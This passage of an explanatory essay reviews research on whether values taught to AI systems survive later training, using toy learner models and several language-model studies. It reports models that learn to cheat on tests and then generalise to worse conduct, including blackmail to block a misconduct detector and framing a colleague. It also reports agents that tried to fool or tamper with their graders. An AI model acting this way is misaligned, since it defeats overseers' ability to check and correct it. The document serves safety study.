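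The match is exact only when all the copies share the same verdict. If each robot answered to its own family, good and bad luck would average out across the lineage, and it would grow fastest if every copy chose the task. If the verdict were shared only half the time, the lineage would grow fastest with 88 per cent of copies choosing the task. Matching the judges also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because if people rewarded hiding the pieces four times in five, the fastest-growing lineage would hide them that often.

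A population can reach this balance through learning or through selection. Suppose a learner starts with no preference and counts verdicts. After n verdicts, of which k favoured the task, it chooses the task with probability

(1 + k) / (2 + n)

Suppose instead that nobody learns. The population starts with many lineages, each with its own fixed share f, and every share from 0 to 1 is equally common. After each verdict, the lineages that suit it multiply. Brennan and colleagues show that the average share across this population follows the same formula as the learner's share. For example, after one verdict for conduct, both the learner and the population choose the task a third of the time.

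This is a good theoretical argument that the rewards matter more than the route. But the teaching in this model consists entirely of verdicts, the channel that Turing thought too narrow. Nobody demonstrates anything, gives a reason or gradually withdraws help, so we can't tell from the result whether those parts of an upbringing add anything.

### A hundred lessons in conduct

Suppose people never reward hiding the pieces, and the robots have had 100 broken cups to learn from. By the counting rule, a robot now hides the pieces with probability 1/102, or about 1 per cent. The robots then enter a sandbox where the scorer always rewards the task. After n more broken cups, the probability is

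(1 + n) / (102 + n)

It reaches one half when n is 100, so 100 task-only exposures reverse the disposition that 100 lessons created. Reversing the effect of 1,000 lessons would take 1,000 exposures.

The first violation comes much sooner. Suppose an inspector checks one randomly chosen robot each time. The chance of catching it hiding the pieces is 1/102 on the first check, 2/103 on the second, and so on. The chance of getting through n checks without a violation is

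(101/102) × (101/103) × … × (101/(101 + n))

The chance that the inspector has seen no violation is 53 per cent after 11 checks and 48 per cent after 12. So by the twelfth check the inspector has more likely than not seen one, even though about nine robots in ten still behave well. More lessons help less here, because the wait for a first violation grows only with the square root of the number of lessons.

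A company with many robots would have even less time. If inspectors checked 100 robots at once, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding a violation on the first check, before the sandbox had taught the robots anything. The robots' typical behaviour would still make the lessons appear to be holding, but a company that couldn't tolerate a single failure would probably already have had one.

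### Forgetting and replay

The counting learner resists change in the sandbox because it retains every earlier verdict. Brennan and colleagues also consider a learner that moves a tenth of the way towards each new verdict. Even if this learner enters the sandbox with no tendency to hide the pieces, its probability of hiding them after n exposures is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes one half at the seventh exposure. More lessons beforehand can't delay the reversal past that exposure.

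| Learner | Lessons in conduct | Task-only exposures to reverse its disposition | First violation likelier than not after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Remembers everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Remembers everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Forgets | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Forgets | Any very large number | 7 | 5 |

Teaching values first does not make them last longer in either learner. For the learner that remembers everything, only the totals matter, so 100 lessons after the sandbox do as much good as 100 before it. For the one that forgets, recent lessons matter most. To justify teaching values from the start, Minai and Aydin et al. need an effect the model lacks, such as early lessons changing how the agent interprets later ones.

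A learner with a good memory also retains bad lessons. After 100 exposures in a sandbox, a counting learner would need about 100 lessons in conduct to recover, while a forgetful one would need only a few. Forgetting also helps when people's judgments change, because old verdicts become misleading.

Neural networks don't keep explicit counts, so Brennan and colleagues trained small ones to see whether they behaved similarly. Each network received two numbers, for how valuable the task was and how serious the breach of conduct would be, and learned to predict which choice people would reward. In 60 of the 144 combinations, people never rewarded choosing the task. The networks saw each combination about 139 times during socialization and then about 21 more times in the sandbox.

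The result depended on replay, which means training on stored past examples along with new ones. A network that replayed its whole history broke the rule 12 per cent of the time by the end of the sandbox, close to the counting learner's 13 per cent. Networks that saw only the newest example broke it more than 97 per cent of the time after three or four exposures per combination. When the sandbox came first, replay instead slowed learning of the rule. The network with replay still broke the rule about 10 per cent of the time after 20,000 rounds of human verdicts, while one without replay fell below that rate within about 30 rounds.

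Another network learned to repeat its own rewarded actions instead of predicting verdicts. With replay, it got through the sandbox without ever breaking the rule. But when the researchers offered it tasks more valuable than any it had encountered, it broke the rule up to 69 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the predicting network with replay. Good conduct that survives further training can therefore still fail in a new situation.

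### When to forbid instead

A designer could avoid the whole problem by building in a rule that no experience can change. A penalty for breaking the rule would not be enough. Brennan and colleagues consider an agent that gives fixed weights to the value of the task, u, and the seriousness of the breach, v, and chooses the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^(bv − au))

However serious a breach is (v), the agent will almost certainly commit it if the task is valuable enough (u). With the weights that best fit the simulated human judgments, the agent commits a serious breach (v = 2.5) less than 1 per cent of the time when u is 1, but more than 99 per cent of the time when u is 6. Raising the task's value doesn't have this effect on the counting learner, because it responds to how often people reward a choice and ignores how much is at stake.

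An absolute prohibition is the safest design if the designer is right that people never reward the forbidden act. If the designer is wrong, the prohibition can end the deployment. The table compares three designs over 139 exposures, with survival figures for a company that runs 100 copies. In the third column, a single violation ends the whole deployment. In the last column, people reward the supposedly forbidden act 5 per cent of the time, and the deployment ends if they reward it when no copy has chosen it.

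| Design | Expected violations by one monitored copy, if people never reward the act | Chance of survival, if people never reward the act | Chance of survival, if people sometimes reward it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns with no initial preference | 4.5 | Under 0.01% | 92% |
| Starts as if it had had 10,000 lessons in conduct | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| Absolute prohibition | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

Prohibition therefore suits rules that the designer is sure of, especially when one violation would be disastrous, while learning suits rules that may be wrong or change. Anthropic's constitution similarly combines a few firm rules with a great deal of judgment. Telling a language model never to do something isn't a prohibition in this sense, because a prohibition requires the probability of the act to be exactly zero, and an instruction doesn't guarantee that.

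Refusing a rewarded task is fatal only because a copy that makes the wrong choice leaves no descendants. Real customers seldom discard a robot for being too careful. If a robot that refuses a rewarded task keeps half its copies, the fastest-growing lineage always refuses as long as people reward the task no more than half the time. A learner that follows this policy after 100 lessons in conduct would commit no violations in its first 100 sandbox exposures, whereas the matching learner has probably committed one within 12 exposures. Much of the fragility of taught conduct therefore comes from the harsh selection rule, and better lessons would not remove that part.

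### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission is deception. It assumes that the environment judges agents accurately and that they can't influence its verdict, but real agents have tried to influence how they are graded. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tasks, and roughly 700 of them took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. An independent investigation found that much of what the agents did was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

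If the robot hides the pieces of the broken cup, the family sees a clean floor and praises it. A hundred such evenings would teach the robot to hide things, even though they would look like lessons in good conduct. The human environment then rewards the same behaviour as the sandbox, and the model's reassuring result about persistence no longer applies. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't cover agents that manipulate evaluators or exploit a flawed reward.

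The agents also have only two options. A real robot could ask the family what to do, which might avoid many of the conflicts. Whoever gives the verdicts decides what counts as good conduct, so socialization would teach bad values just as well as good ones.

### Cheating that spreads

In the model, a robot that learns to hide cups in a sandbox doesn't become less careful with jigsaws, because it keeps a separate count for each situation. Language models, however, carry lessons from one situation to another. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained language models on programming tasks that the models could pass by cheating. The models learned to cheat, and began to cooperate with malicious people, reason about harmful goals and sabotage safety research.

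In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect with the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, along with hints about how to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. The models that learned to cheat ended up cheating almost every time. They also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios. One let the model use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system for detecting its misconduct, and another let it frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. The hints made cheating easier to find, but *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learn to exploit loopholes without being told to.

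Jose and Stastny tested whether a lesson taught before task training could stop the spread. Inoculation prompting, which presents cheating as acceptable during training, stopped it in their experiment, although another group found no benefit in the models it tested. But a developer can't use inoculation prompting during training that someone else controls, so Jose and Stastny first trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find and fix loopholes.

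By ordinary tests, the model had learned what the documents taught. It spoke well of this kind of cheating, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating. But the documents made the problem worse. After the model learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between cheating and misconduct. When they used documents to create a new association between cheating and particular ethical opinions, later training did bring out those opinions.

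This lesson was about how to interpret cheating, so it is only indirect evidence about lessons in honesty. But it suggests that asking a model about its values is a poor way to predict how further training will change them. A robot could explain very well why hiding breakages is wrong and still become less trustworthy in general after a month in a sandbox that rewarded it for hiding them.

### Which traits training makes more common

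Teaching before task training could still help by making bad behaviour rare at the start. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adapts an equation from population genetics to predict how a behaviour spreads during reinforcement learning. Let π be the share of a model's attempts that show the behaviour, L = ln(π / (1 − π)) its log-odds, g its advantage in reward over the alternatives, and c a constant for the training method. Then

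dL/dt ≈ c g π(1 − π)

A rare behaviour spreads slowly because training has few chances to reinforce it. If its scoring advantage stays constant, a behaviour that starts in 1 per cent of attempts takes about eight times as long to reach half of all attempts as one that starts in 10 per cent. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a similar pattern as "rich-get-richer". An upbringing that made hiding rare would therefore give developers much more time to notice the problem, but hiding would still spread as long as it earned higher scores.

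Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that one such pressure is variety in the training tasks, which makes a model more likely to start seeking reward. Working out what the scorer rewards helps in every task, while a trick for hiding broken cups helps only when a cup breaks. If this is right, developers who add variety to prevent narrow bad habits may instead encourage approval seeking.

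Evidence from real models is mixed. OpenAI's o3 became more responsive to its grader over a long training run. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so both results could be correct.

Reinforcement learning that rewards good conduct can also strengthen it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model. The model's conduct improved in subjects outside the training, and it became better at resisting prompts to play a harmful character. Results with other models were much weaker, possibly because the training data weren't good enough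 or because newer models had less room to improve. These findings fit Brennan and colleagues' view that what the environment rewards is decisive, though the reward in the OpenAI study was also closer to teaching than a simple check of whether the model completed a task.

### Values introduced in pretraining

Aydin and colleagues hope that a model raised on the right text from the first token will find its values hard to separate from its skills. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea by training language models from scratch. About 1 per cent of one model's training text consisted of invented documents in which AI systems behaved well when a lot was at stake. They then gave the models scenarios with one good and one bad option. The ordinary model chose the bad option 45 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on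 the invented documents. That model also did better on scenarios that none of the documents covered.

Both models then went through the same training as chat assistants. When a prompt also asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with the extra documents chose the bad option 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model without them. The benefit had lasted, but the assistant training included its own safety examples, so it was a much less demanding test than a sandbox. The scenarios were also multiple-choice questions, so they measured which option a model picked, not how it would act during a long task.

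In their experiments, adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. If that holds more generally, developers could add values to an existing model near the end of pretraining without rewriting all of its training data, which would weaken the case for model raising.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, ran a harsher test. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained one model on 190 million tokens about a Charter, a set of rules for sharing work fairly among the crews, and another on text about maximising profit. They then trained both on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When the researchers later made the fair choice conflict with the cheapest one, the first model followed the Charter 90 per cent of the time.

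They then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones in which the assistant chose profit over the Charter. The model's rate of following the Charter fell from 90 to 13 per cent. The other 8,028 examples were consistent with either motive, so only the 164 showed which one the trainers wanted. Still, those 164 clear examples had more effect on the model's behaviour than the 190 million tokens of text it had been trained on earlier. The model trained on text about profit was somewhat more resistant, and its rate of choosing profit fell from 92 to 46 per cent when the 164 examples favoured the Charter.

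After the model stopped following the Charter, its answers still showed knowledge of the rules and a stated preference for rules over profit, so a family that interviewed such a robot would find nothing wrong.

Baines and colleagues also found that the effect of reading about the Charter depended on the method of later training. With ordinary fine-tuning on examples, the reading raised one model's rate of following the Charter by 34 percentage points. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the gain was only 8 points, although no reward had contradicted the Charter. Versions that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the Charter but still chose the cheaper crew.

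The experiment used a simple invented world, and the researchers ran most conditions once. The other evidence they cite is mixed. Jonathan Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training on documents about a constitution improved conduct in new tasks, and that the improvement could survive later reinforcement learning. Tomek Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that similar effects tended to disappear when models were trained to reason. So early values can survive some kinds of later training, but nobody can yet say reliably which.

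### An experiment on language models

Brennan and colleagues write that existing studies of conflicts between goals and rules don't isolate the mechanisms in their model. They propose an experiment with an open-weight language model, one whose connection strengths anyone can download and change:

1. Give the model tasks that each pair a goal with a rule of conduct, and vary the value of the goal and the seriousness of a breach separately.
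2. Train some copies on human verdicts and then in a sandbox, and others in the reverse order. Vary the length of each phase.
3. Within each group, have some copies predict which choice people rewarded and others learn from the rewards for their own choices. Let some replay their whole history and others train only on new examples.
4. Measure whether violations increase with the value of the goal, how many sandbox exposures it takes to cause a first violation and to reverse the disposition, and how much human feedback undoes the sandbox.

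They would also test whether a penalty for departing from the socialized model slows its corruption. If language models resemble the counting learner, copies given ten times as many lessons should take about ten times as long to reverse, but only about three times as long to commit a first violation. If they resemble the forgetful learner, extra lessons should make little difference without replay.

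This would be a good test of persistence, but it wouldn't compare teaching with competitive search, because people contribute only verdicts. The experiments by Tice, by Baines, and by Jose and Stastny don't compare them either, because none involved teaching one group of copies, selecting another and then giving both the same task training.

Researchers could extend the proposal to do this by adding two groups to the copies that learn from verdicts. The same judges would teach one group in full, and in the other they would only choose which variants to copy. All three groups would then enter the same sandbox.

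Mathematically, if the selected group starts with enough variety, it should behave on average like the group that learns from verdicts, because both receive the same information. If the taught group keeps its good conduct for longer than the other two, demonstrations and reasons add something that verdicts can't. If conduct declines at the same rate in all three groups, a developer could use the cheapest method and spend the savings on rewarding good conduct during later training.

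The sandbox should also include some breakages that the judges cannot discover, and the researchers should count these separately. If a group behaves well only when the judges can check, it has learned to keep the judges satisfied, however long its good record lasts.
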